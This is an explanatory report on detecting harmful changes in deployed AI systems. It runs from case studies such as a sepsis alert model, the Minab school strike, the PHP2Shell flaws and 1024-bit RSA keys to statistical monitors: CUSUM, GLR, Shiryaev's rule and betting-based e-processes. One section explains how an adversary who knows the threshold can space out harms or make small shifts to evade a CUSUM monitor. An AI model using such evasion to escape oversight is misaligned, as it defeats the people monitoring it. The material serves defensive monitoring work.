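A hospital can monitor the number of alerts without waiting for diagnoses, but a change in that number is ambiguous. Suppose that 5% of patients have sepsis, and that the model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 patients, it flags about 88, and 40 of those alerts are correct. If new patients push the false-alarm rate to 20%, the model flags 230 patients, and still only 40 alerts are correct. But it would also flag 230 if its accuracy had not changed and the share of patients with sepsis had risen to 24%, in which case the hospital would need the alerts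 more than before. Doctors have to examine patients to find out which change has occurred.

Michigan confirmed its first Covid cases on March 10, 2020, so the hospital switched the model off somewhere between three and seven weeks later.

### The school in Minab

Records can also go out of date when nobody rechecks what they describe. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US forces used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI.

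The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

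If the accounts of outdated intelligence are right, the records no longer matched the building's use. Software could have handled those records exactly as its designers intended and still have supported an attack on children. The evidence of the error was in recent images of the site or in the knowledge of people who lived nearby, not in the software's output. The reports of ignored warnings suggest a different failure, in which somebody had the evidence and others did not act on it. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each failure contributed or how long the records had been wrong.

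Even if places rarely change, errors build up in a long list. If one site in 100 changes its use each year, about 49 of 1,000 entries last checked five years ago would be wrong. Striking 1,000 targets in a day means hitting one every 86 seconds on average. Many people can check targets at the same time, but that pace leaves little time to recheck each one.

### A discovery that made ordinary websites dangerous

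In October 2026, a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, became public before there was a fix. A company might have allowed an AI agent to set up public PHP websites, which was a routine task in September. By the evening of October 20, the same commands could have opened a server to attackers.

Two related flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a web server without a password. The code had been vulnerable for years, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists affected versions back to 5.4.0, released in 2012. One flaw occurred when a request used up PHP's permitted memory at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

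The change was in who knew about the flaws and how to exploit them. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing an issue from a security audit. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work stalled repeatedly. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The fix then became the foundation's top security priority.

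The developers planned to keep the details private until the fix was ready, but the flaws' official reference numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The fix came out on October 21, about 23 hours after the leak and 71 days after Calif's report.

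The danger may have started before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, received the first suspicious requests about 16 hours before the fix. The decoys recorded attempts but couldn't be broken into, so OffSeq's data don't show whether the attacks would have worked.

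Server logs could contain traces of an attack, but the servers' owners had to learn what to look for. Bencherchali, Tait and Erdogan (2026) published search rules for the monitoring software Splunk in *Analytics Story* on October 22. The rules match patterns such as unusually large requests that end in a server error, or memory running out at the same time as a web request. Before the leak, an administrator could easily have taken either for an ordinary fault.

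The announcement alerted owners and attackers at the same time. Once the fix was out, attackers could also compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. One software distributor, Chainguard, published the corrected files early on October 21, and the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study them while everyone else was still waiting. Anyone who didn't update was therefore worse off after the release than before it. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

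Many owners shut their sites down within hours. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*), and hundreds of sites went offline around the world. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle that question, because the attack may have been hard to carry out, or the shutdowns and updates may have worked.

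Even after the fix, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 23 that another flaw had reopened the same route. An October record that a server was "patched against PHP2Shell" would have been falsely reassuring about five weeks later.

### A factoring record and old keys

Progress in breaking codes can make an action unsafe even when the software has no flaw. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Longer numbers, measured in bits, are harder to factor.

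The RSA challenge numbers exist to test progress in factoring. From 2020 the public record for factoring one of them stood at 829 bits, but PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that it had been broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the help of its coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such processors.

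That statement is an extrapolation from 896 bits, but the arithmetic supports taking it seriously. For the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, the work needed to factor N grows roughly as

exp[(64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829 bits, and 1024 bits takes about 30 times as much as 896. Both figures are approximate because the formula leaves out some smaller terms. Thirty times the work is expensive, but an organisation with enough processors could do it.

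Suppose an AI agent installs software updates if they carry a valid signature from a 1024-bit key. An attacker who factors the key can sign a malicious update, which will pass the agent's check and appear in the log with a valid signature, just as a genuine update would. Encrypting messages with a key that was safe by the standards of its day can also lead to harm years later, because someone who copied the messages can read them after factoring the key.

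NIST told US federal agencies to stop using 1024-bit RSA keys to create signatures after 2013. Owners who still relied on such keys in September 2026 had been ignoring outside advice for more than 12 years.

### Signals inside the logs and signals from outside

| Change | Trace in the system's own logs | What had to come from outside | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | More flattering replies | Little, once someone tested for flattery | About 5 days |
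| Personal use of ChatGPT | Topics, conversation length and signs of distress | What happened to users afterwards | Months |
| Covid and the sepsis alarm | A change in the pattern of alerts | Diagnoses | About 3–7 weeks |
| Minab school | Probably none | How people were using the building | Unknown |
| PHP flaws | Odd requests and errors, if anyone attacked | What those traces meant | 71 days from working attack to fix |
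| 1024-bit RSA keys | None that distinguishes a forged signature | Progress in factoring | More than 12 years for some owners |

A company can detect a change in its own data when the change alters what the system receives or produces. For example, new users write different messages, and new patients have different measurements. The company may still need data on outcomes from elsewhere to tell whether these differences are harmful. Changes like those in the Minab and RSA cases are harder to detect, because the facts behind an action can change while the inputs and outputs look the same.

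There is a strict limit here. If a log has the same probability distribution before and after a change, then for any monitor that uses only the log, and for every n,

P(alarm within n observations | change) = P(alarm within n observations | no change).

The monitor will raise alarms just as often whether or not anything has happened. A better algorithm or more of the same data cannot fix this, so the company needs a new source of information, such as a recent photograph, a security bulletin or a call from someone affected.

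An outside signal helps only people who know that it applies to them. On the day of the PHP fix, according to InfoQ, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. A company could save that time by recording the outside facts that each approved action depends on, such as the software version, the length of a key or the date when someone last checked an address, and searching those records whenever a warning came out. This would not have helped on October 17, when Amazon recorded the early attempt against PHP, because there was no public warning yet.

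## How change-point detection raises an alarm

Even when a change affects the recorded outcomes, a monitor has to distinguish it from chance. Suppose an average of one in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions causes harm. Three harms among the next 1,000 actions might mean that something has changed, but three or more would occur about 8% of the time even if nothing had.

The first control charts, which Walter Shewhart designed for factories, used each observation separately to decide whether to raise an alarm. That doesn't work when each outcome is either harmful or harmless, because such a chart must raise an alarm at every harm or at none. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations, a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

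### Adding up the evidence

Let X_t be 1 if interaction t causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. Let p0 be the harm rate before the change and p1 the higher rate that the monitor should detect. Each outcome gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the change than before:

- a harmful outcome scores ℓ(1) = log(p1 / p0);
- a harmless outcome scores ℓ(0) = log((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)).

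All logarithms here are natural. If p0 is 0.1% and p1 is 1%, a harm is ten times as likely after the change, so it scores log 10, or about 2.30. A harmless outcome is slightly less likely after the change and scores about −0.009, so about 254 harmless outcomes cancel the score from one harm.

If the change began at interaction k, the evidence for it by time t is the sum of the scores from k to t. Nobody knows k, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The largest sum ending at t either extends the largest sum ending at t − 1 or starts afresh, which gives a simple recursion:

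W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ(X_t)), with W_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. It has to store only one number, however long the record.

The reset to zero prevents a long safe period from hiding a later change, because the sum is never below zero when the change happens. In the example, the scores fall by an average of 0.0067 per interaction before the change and rise by 0.0141 afterwards. Without the reset, the sum would be about −670 after 100,000 safe interactions. Once the harm rate rose to 1%, the sum would need nearly 48,000 more interactions to get back to zero, and about 480 people might be harmed in that time.

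A higher threshold means fewer false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound of e^b on the average run length, the average number of interactions before a false alarm, when the threshold is b. A company that wants at most one false alarm per million interactions on average can therefore set b = log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Six harms in a row would reach that threshold, and so would about ten harms spread over 980 interactions.

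### The limit on speed

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how quickly any procedure could detect a change, given a limit on false alarms. The answer depends on how much evidence an average interaction supplies after the change. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes after and before the change:

D = p1 · log(p1 / p0) + (1 − p1) · log((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)).

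It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If γ is the required average run length, then for large γ the worst-case average delay of any procedure is at least about

log γ / D.

"Worst-case" here means that the timing of the change and the outcomes before it delay detection as much as possible. For CUSUM, this happens when the score is zero at the time of the change.

Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the average interval between false alarms, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one false alarm per million interactions to one per ten million raises the threshold by 2.3, which delays detection by about 160 more interactions in the example.

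In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain how Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit. Lorden considered a collection of tests, one starting at every interaction, each with a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm. If nothing changes, the collection's first alarm takes at least 1/α interactions on average. If something changes, the collection raises an alarm on average at least as fast as a single test started at the moment of the change. CUSUM with the threshold log(1/α) is equivalent to running this collection.

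Lorden's result was asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as false alarms become very rare. Fifteen years later, Moustakides proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that CUSUM is exactly optimal. If its threshold is set to give exactly the required average run length, no other procedure that meets this requirement has a shorter worst-case average delay. Other procedures can still be faster in easier cases. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the very start, but some other procedures were faster when it came later.

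The table applies the formula log γ / D with one false alarm per million interactions.

| Harm rate before and after | D | Interactions until alarm | Harms until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.0141 | about 980 | about 10 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.000387 | about 35,700 | about 71 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.0822 | about 170 | about 2 |

With the smaller rise, seven times as many people are harmed before the alarm. For small rises, D is roughly (p1 − p0)² / (2·p0), so halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long. A low starting rate makes the delay much shorter, because one or two cases are strong evidence when harm is normally very rare.

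These figures are first-order approximations, and a well-tuned monitor can raise the alarm sooner. In the third row, harm normally occurs once in a million interactions, so a company can raise the alarm at the first harm and still have only one false alarm per million interactions. When the rate rises to 1%, the alarm comes after an average of 100 interactions and one harm. In the first row, the guarantee e^b is very cautious, because a threshold of 13.8 gives roughly 300 million interactions between false alarms. Lowering the threshold to about 8.1 reduces that to one million and cuts the average delay to about 570 interactions and six harms. The same tuning cuts the delay in the second row to about 12,000 interactions and 25 harms.

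Real monitors rarely have the right scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the point at which a language model starts making things up as a change point. The detectors read 33 measurements for each token, which is a word or part of a word. With one false alarm every 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. A trained neural network caught fewer than a third of the cases, with a delay of 11–13 tokens in those it caught. Counting the misses, the delay was 56–66 tokens.

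Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. But the figure of 1.3 is doubtful, because the formula behind it is meant for much rarer false alarms and because Itkin estimated D by assuming that the measurements follow independent bell curves. A CUSUM detector built on the same assumption took 41 tokens, which Itkin attributes to that assumption.

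### When people check only some outcomes

The figures above assume that someone finds out whether each interaction did harm. If a company checks a random 1% of interactions, it still needs about 980 checked outcomes to detect a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%. That takes about 98,000 interactions, during which about 980 harms occur, and the reviewers see only about ten of those harms.

This calculation still allows one false alarm per million checks, or one per 100 million interactions. If the company instead allows one false alarm per million interactions, checked or not, it needs an average run length of 10,000 checks. The delay then falls to about 65,000 interactions, during which about 650 harms occur. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay a little, but checking twice as many interactions halves it.

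Halme and Koivunen describe a scanning rule for an observer who can watch only one of several streams at a time. The observer stays with a stream until its CUSUM score reaches the alarm threshold or returns to zero, then moves to the next. A reviewer responsible for ten tools could check one outcome from each in turn. After finding a harm, the reviewer would stay with that tool until about 250 harmless outcomes had brought its score back to zero. The reviewer should still choose outcomes at random within each tool, because picking messages that look suspicious will turn up more harm than the starting rate predicts even when nothing has changed.

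### When the new harm rate is unknown

CUSUM needs a value for p1, and a bad choice can make it nearly useless. Suppose the company sets its monitor to detect a rise to 1%, but the rate rises only to 0.2%. Harms are now twice as common, but on average the harmless outcomes still lower the score more than the harms raise it, so it keeps falling back to zero. The score trends upward only if the new rate exceeds about 0.39%. With a threshold of 13.8, this monitor takes roughly a million interactions and 2,000 harms to raise an alarm, while one set to detect 0.2% takes 35,700 interactions and 71 harms.

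The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the new rate from the data. For every possible starting point k, it takes the m outcomes since then and calculates the share that were harmful, q. If q is above p0, the evidence for a change at k is

m · [ q · log(q / p0) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p0)) ].

The test uses the largest value over all starting points. The bracketed expression is the divergence D, with the observed rate in place of p1. Twelve harms in the last 1,500 interactions would push the value above 13.8, and so would 72 in the last 36,000. The test can therefore detect both a sharp rise over a short stretch and a slight rise over a long one.

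Trying many possible rates makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be modestly higher. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Lorden showed that for a broad family of distributions, the GLR version of CUSUM also reaches the limit log γ / D as false alarms become very rare. Halme and Koivunen report a more precise bound that adds half of log(log γ) to log γ for one unknown quantity. When log γ is 13.8, this adds about 1.3.

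Computation is a bigger drawback. The GLR test has no simple recursion, so it must re-examine the possible starting points after each outcome, and engineers often limit it to a recent window. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) limited the test to starting points within the last 700 observations in its simulations. That window was long enough for the large shift studied there, but it would be far too short for a harm rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, because 700 interactions would contain only one or two harms.

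An alternative that needs less computation is to run several CUSUM monitors side by side, each set to a different new rate. With four monitors, adding log 4 (about 1.4) to each threshold preserves the overall false-alarm guarantee.

### Gradual drift

Suppose the harm rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% over 100,000 interactions, instead of jumping as in the earlier examples, and the company tolerates a rate of 0.2%. The rate passes that limit after about 11,100 interactions. By the same first-order estimate, even a monitor designed for this exact rise would need about 24,600 interactions from the start of the rise to raise an alarm, after about 52 harms. The early part of the rise provides almost no evidence because the rate is still close to normal.

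A monitor can follow a rate that keeps changing by using a window of recent outcomes. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) estimates the new rate from a fixed number of preceding outcomes and uses that estimate to score the next one, which keeps the recursion simple. But the estimate is poor when harms are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a window of 200 outcomes contains no harm about 82% of the time. An estimated rate of zero would imply that harm is impossible, so the designer has to set a minimum above zero.

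Another option is an exponentially weighted moving average, Z_t = λ·X_t + (1 − λ)·Z_{t−1}, which gives recent outcomes more weight. With λ = 0.001, about half the weight falls on the last 700 outcomes. Xie and colleagues note that the average can be calculated without knowing either rate, although the company still needs to know what is normal to choose a threshold.

Updating the starting rate from recent data as well lets the monitor adapt to harmless seasonal changes, but it can also hide a slow rise in harm. If the company recalculates the normal rate every month and harm grows by 5% a month, no month looks unusual compared with the last, but after a year the rate has risen by about 80%. Keeping one monitor with a fixed starting rate avoids this problem.

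### Shiryaev's Bayesian rule

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a different approach in the 1960s. If the company can say in advance how likely a change is, it can calculate the probability that one has already happened and raise an alarm when that probability is high enough.

In the simplest version, the change has the same probability, ρ, of occurring at each interaction. Let π_t be the probability, given the outcomes so far, that it has occurred by time t. The update has two steps:

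1. Allow for a change since the last outcome: r = π_{t−1} + (1 − π_{t−1})·ρ.
2. Account for the new outcome: π_t = r·L / (r·L + 1 − r), where L is the probability of that outcome after the change divided by its probability before.

The rule raises an alarm when π_t reaches 1 − α. If the assumptions hold, the probability that the alarm comes before the change is at most α.

Suppose ρ is one in 100,000 and a change would raise the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%. After a long run of harmless outcomes, the probability that a change has occurred settles at about one in 900. A single harm raises it to about one in 90. More harms in quick succession could raise it above 99%, but a few hundred harmless outcomes would then reverse most of that increase.

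Unlike CUSUM, this rule can use information from outside the log. The company can raise ρ on the day a tool gets a new version, or after a security bulletin. But the guarantee depends on a correct prior, and few companies could say how often an attacker will alter a tool. Karunamuni and Zhang studied an empirical Bayes rule, which uses data to fill gaps in the prior, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*.

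The probability π_t can also help decide when to check. A variant in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) skips observations while the probability of a change is below a second, lower threshold. The probability rises during the gap because a change becomes more likely as time passes, so checking eventually resumes. This would let a company with few reviewers check less in quiet periods and more after a suspicious outcome.

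### When the assumptions fail

CUSUM's guarantees assume that outcomes are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for change-point alarms on deployed language models but warns that interactions with these models depend on one another. For example, users adapt to earlier answers, and tools create feedback loops. Suppose the overall harm rate is still 0.1%, but harms arrive in bursts of seven because a customer keeps retrying a request that fails. Each burst pushes the CUSUM score past the threshold of 13.8, so the monitor gives a false alarm about every 7,000 interactions, when the company expected at most one per million.

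One remedy is to count affected customers or separate incidents instead of messages. Another is to score each outcome by its probability given everything before it. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that does this and remains asymptotically optimal under certain conditions, but it requires a good model of how outcomes depend on one another.

A wrong estimate of the starting rate can also cause false alarms. If a monitor is set to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% but the true starting rate is 0.15%, its score drifts upward even though nothing has changed. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires finding about 100 harms, which means checking about 100,000 interactions. A company that checks only 1% of its interactions would need ten million of them, and the rate may well have changed by then.

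Some tests estimate both the starting failure rate and the new one. Huang and Veeravalli's test requires an initial period with no change, and in their simulations, not knowing the starting rate delayed detection more than not knowing the new one. In *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, Gordon and Pollak (1997) studied how to control false alarms when the starting distribution is only partly known. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) fixed the acceptable delay and minimised false alarms, reversing the usual problem. That suits a company that knows how much harm it can accept before an alarm but not how often its system normally fails. E-processes also relax some of these assumptions.

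The labels also have to be accurate. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harms but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. When the true rate of harm rises from 0.1% to 1%, the flagged share rises only from about 1.1% to 1.9%. Detection takes about 5,700 interactions and 57 harms, instead of 980 and 10 with perfect labels. An update that makes the classifier flag more messages could also cause an alarm even if the rate of harm stayed the same. If every label depends on the tool's own report, as with the altered email tool that returned its usual confirmation, the monitor has no evidence of harm. Correct labels that arrive a month late delay the alarm by a month.

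### An adversary who knows the threshold

An attacker can evade a CUSUM monitor set to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1% by causing one harm, waiting about 255 harmless interactions until the score returns to zero, and then causing another. The score climbs further only when ordinary harms happen to fall close to the attacker's. The attacker can keep this up indefinitely at a harm rate of about 0.39%, nearly four times the normal one. A GLR test would detect the attack after about 5,700 interactions, because it can add up evidence for rates below 1%.

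*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary who knows the required average run length, γ, and makes a smaller change to the data when γ is larger. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ. In Lorden's formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, and the size of the change is assumed to stay the same as false alarms become rarer.

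Suppose the attacker raises the harm rate only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Even a CUSUM monitor tuned to exactly that rise would take about 250,000 interactions to raise an alarm, according to a standard approximation for small changes, if it allows one false alarm per million interactions. Alarms would be only four times as frequent as when nothing is wrong, so staff who investigated one might reasonably dismiss it.

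Staying hidden also limits the harm an attacker can do. Those 250,000 interactions would include about 25 harms beyond the usual 250. By the same approximation, that is close to the most extra harm that any constant rate of attack could cause, on average, before the alarm. A larger rise triggers the alarm sooner, and a smaller one adds too little harm in the time available. The maximum grows with the square root of γ, so a company that insists on a quarter as many false alarms lets the attacker cause up to twice as much extra harm.

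### When the first harm is too many

CUSUM treats all harms alike and tries to keep the delay short. If damage accelerates, as when an attacker uses one compromised account to attack others, a company may want to penalise long delays more heavily. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM for a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay. This version adds a small constant to the score at every step, so the score rises faster once a change has begun.

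No such adjustment helps if the first harm is a catastrophe. Every outcome before it is harmless, and harmless outcomes are evidence that nothing has changed. An ordinary CUSUM score therefore stays at zero, and even the lowest threshold can't produce an alarm before the first harm. Adding a constant to the score at every step can produce an earlier alarm, but its timing doesn't depend on whether the system has changed. A company that must prevent even one leak of its whole customer database therefore can't rely on counting leaks.

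A monitor may be able to count near misses, which happen earlier and more often than catastrophes, such as when a second filter blocks an attempt to send large files to an unknown address. The methods above work equally well on near misses if their rate rises before a catastrophe happens. Some changes cause harm without any near misses first, as when the altered email tool leaked the first message it handled.

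## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Many changes in a company's data do no harm, so staff would soon ignore a system that raised an alarm at every change. For example, more customers might write in Spanish, or invoices might get longer at the end of the year. Even changes designed to cause trouble are often harmless. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues removed most or all examples of certain groups from the data they used to train models, then gradually put those groups back. Of 7,273 such shifts, only 1,218 measurably raised the models' average error, and 2,971 raised the share of large errors.

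### Testing the risk instead of the data

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed that a monitor should ignore changes unless they raise the risk above a tolerated level. Risk is the average loss, and the loss can be any measure with fixed bounds, such as 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one. Before release, the company uses labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on the risk. After release, it updates a lower bound on the current risk as outcomes arrive. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

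The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the company can check them after every outcome and still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary significance test doesn't limit that probability when it is repeated. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated a test with a nominal 10% error rate as data came in, its false-alarm rate quickly rose above 10%.

They tested their method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digit off-centre was the only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm, although people would probably find those images the easiest of the distorted images to read. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

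The company can also set a fixed limit on risk instead of comparing the risk with its level before release. A fixed limit is usually safer, because a system that did too much harm from the start shouldn't be held to a looser limit.

When the data keep drifting, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, which rises slowly if harm increases after a long safe period. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the harm rate is 0.1% for 10,000 interactions and then jumps to 5%. The average passes 1% only after another 2,250 interactions and about 110 more harms. Allowing for chance delays detection further.

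### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of the average. Their method treats evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system is doing more harm than the company tolerates. Let L_t be 1 if interaction t causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and let ε be the tolerated probability of harm. After each outcome,

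M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + λ(L_t − ε)), with M_0 = 1.

The gambler must choose the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the outcome. With ε = 1% and λ = 4, a harm multiplies the wealth by 4.96 and a safe outcome multiplies it by 0.96. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the company accepts. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100.

If the probability of harm at some interaction is p, given everything that has happened so far, the wealth changes on average by a factor of 1 + λ(p − ε). If p always stays within the limit ε, this factor is never above 1, so the gambler's average wealth on stopping is at most the one starting unit, whatever rule decides when to stop. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process. If the gambler stops on reaching 100, the average wealth is at least 100 times the chance of getting there. Since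 that average can't exceed 1, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

If the true harm rate is 5% from the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0413 per interaction. At that rate, it reaches the threshold of log 100, or 4.61, after about 112 interactions, five or six of them harmful.

Unlike CUSUM, this test doesn't require an estimate of the normal harm rate, only a limit on it. It also doesn't require independent outcomes. A burst of harms from one customer's retries can still trigger it, though, since three harms in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 122. The alarm would be correct by the test's definition, because the risk did exceed the limit just after the first harm, but staff might consider it a false alarm.

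Like the target rate in CUSUM, the size of the bet determines which changes the test can detect. With λ = 4, the wealth tends to grow only if the harm rate exceeds about 2.5%. With a smaller bet, λ = 1, the test would detect a rate of 2% in about 1,180 interactions but would need about 185 to detect 5%. The company can split its starting unit equally between the two bets, which delays detection of a 5% rate by at most about 17 interactions compared with λ = 4 alone.

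### What a long safe period does to the bet

Most systems work properly for a while before something changes, and a fixed bet loses money until then. After 1,000 safe outcomes, the wealth in the example is 0.96^1000, or about 2 × 10^−18. If the harm rate then rises to 5%, the gambler first has to win back those losses, so the alarm comes after about 1,100 more interactions and 55 harms, ten times as many as before. The logarithm of the wealth behaves like a CUSUM score that never resets to zero.

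Timans and colleagues show that in a simplified case, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the safe period. Their bets are less vulnerable to this delay because the bet size, λ, varies. When the average of past outcomes is below the limit, λ is zero and the wealth doesn't change. But the gambler may then start betting late. For example, after 1,000 safe outcomes, a 5% harm rate takes about 250 interactions to raise the average above a 1% limit.

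Timans and colleagues therefore also tried using only recent outcomes. In one experiment, an image classifier had to recognise pictures unlike its training data, and they increased the share of such pictures in stages. The limits on the error rate and on the false-alarm probability were both 10%. Their betting test had an average delay of 563 steps with the full history and 349 with a window of 50 outcomes. Comparing the average of the last 50 errors with the error limit reduced the delay to 77 steps, but for 71% of the classifier settings they monitored, it raised false alarms more often than the 10% limit allowed. The betting test raised none in 50 runs. On data from a ship's gas turbine that slowly wore out, the same window cut the betting test's delay from 1,416 steps to 394.

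These results are encouraging, but a window weakens the mathematical guarantee because the gambler's wealth rises when an old loss drops out, even without a winning bet.

### Restarting the bet

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, apply Lorden's idea of starting a new test at every interaction to bets, so that one bet always begins just after the change and has no losses to recover. An e-detector combines all these bets, either by adding up their wealth or by taking the largest. The sum has a simple recursion:

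M_t = (1 + λ(L_t − ε)) · (M_{t−1} + 1).

One new unit of money enters at each interaction, so if the risk stays within the limit, the total after t interactions is at most t on average. The total therefore takes at least 100 interactions on average to reach 100. This guarantee is much weaker than the previous one, because it covers only the average number of interactions before a false alarm, and false alarms can keep happening. To have at most one false alarm per million interactions on average, the company must raise the threshold to a million.

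With that threshold, the largest single bet detects a 5% harm rate after about 335 interactions, about 17 of them harmful, however long the safe period was. The sum needs only about 250 interactions because it settles at 24 after many safe outcomes instead of falling towards zero, so it starts closer to the threshold.

E-detectors also work when the data's distribution is unknown. Shin and colleagues used one on the score differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' games, assuming only that no difference exceeded 80 points. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

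A company can keep the stronger promise if all the bets share a single unit of money. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives later bets smaller shares of that unit, but the shares shrink slowly. The bet that starts after 1,000 interactions gets about one part in 69,000, which is far more than the 2 × 10^−18 left from a bet that has been losing since the beginning.

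The table gives approximate delays for the example when λ = 4 and the harm rate rises to 5%. The row for new money uses the largest single bet.

| Way of betting | Limit on false alarms | Delay with no safe period | Delay after 1,000 safe outcomes | Delay after 1,000,000 safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 1% chance of ever having one | 112 | 1,100 | 989,000 |
| New money at every interaction | One per million interactions on average | 335 | 335 | 335 |
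| One unit shared among all starting times | 1% chance of ever having one | 140 | 380 | 580 |

With the shared unit, the delay still grows with the logarithm of the safe period. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even one that uses the exact distributions before and after the change.

An overall harm rate can hide one dangerous action, whichever bet the company uses. Suppose an email tool handles one in 500 of an agent's actions and starts leaking every message. The overall harm rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points and might stay well below 1%. A separate test for each tool would reveal the problem. With 100 tools, the company could allow each test a false-alarm probability of 0.01%, which sets the threshold at 10,000. A fresh bet would pass that threshold after six leaked messages.

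### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale applies the same betting idea to ranks. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game. The company scores how strange each case is, for example by the gap between a model's prediction and the true value. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of earlier cases at least as strange as the new one. If the new case is stranger than 96 of 99 earlier ones, its p-value is between 0.03 and 0.04.

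If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who bets on small p-values can multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, but a run of strange cases makes the wealth grow, since a p-value of 0.035, for example, multiplies it by 1.465.

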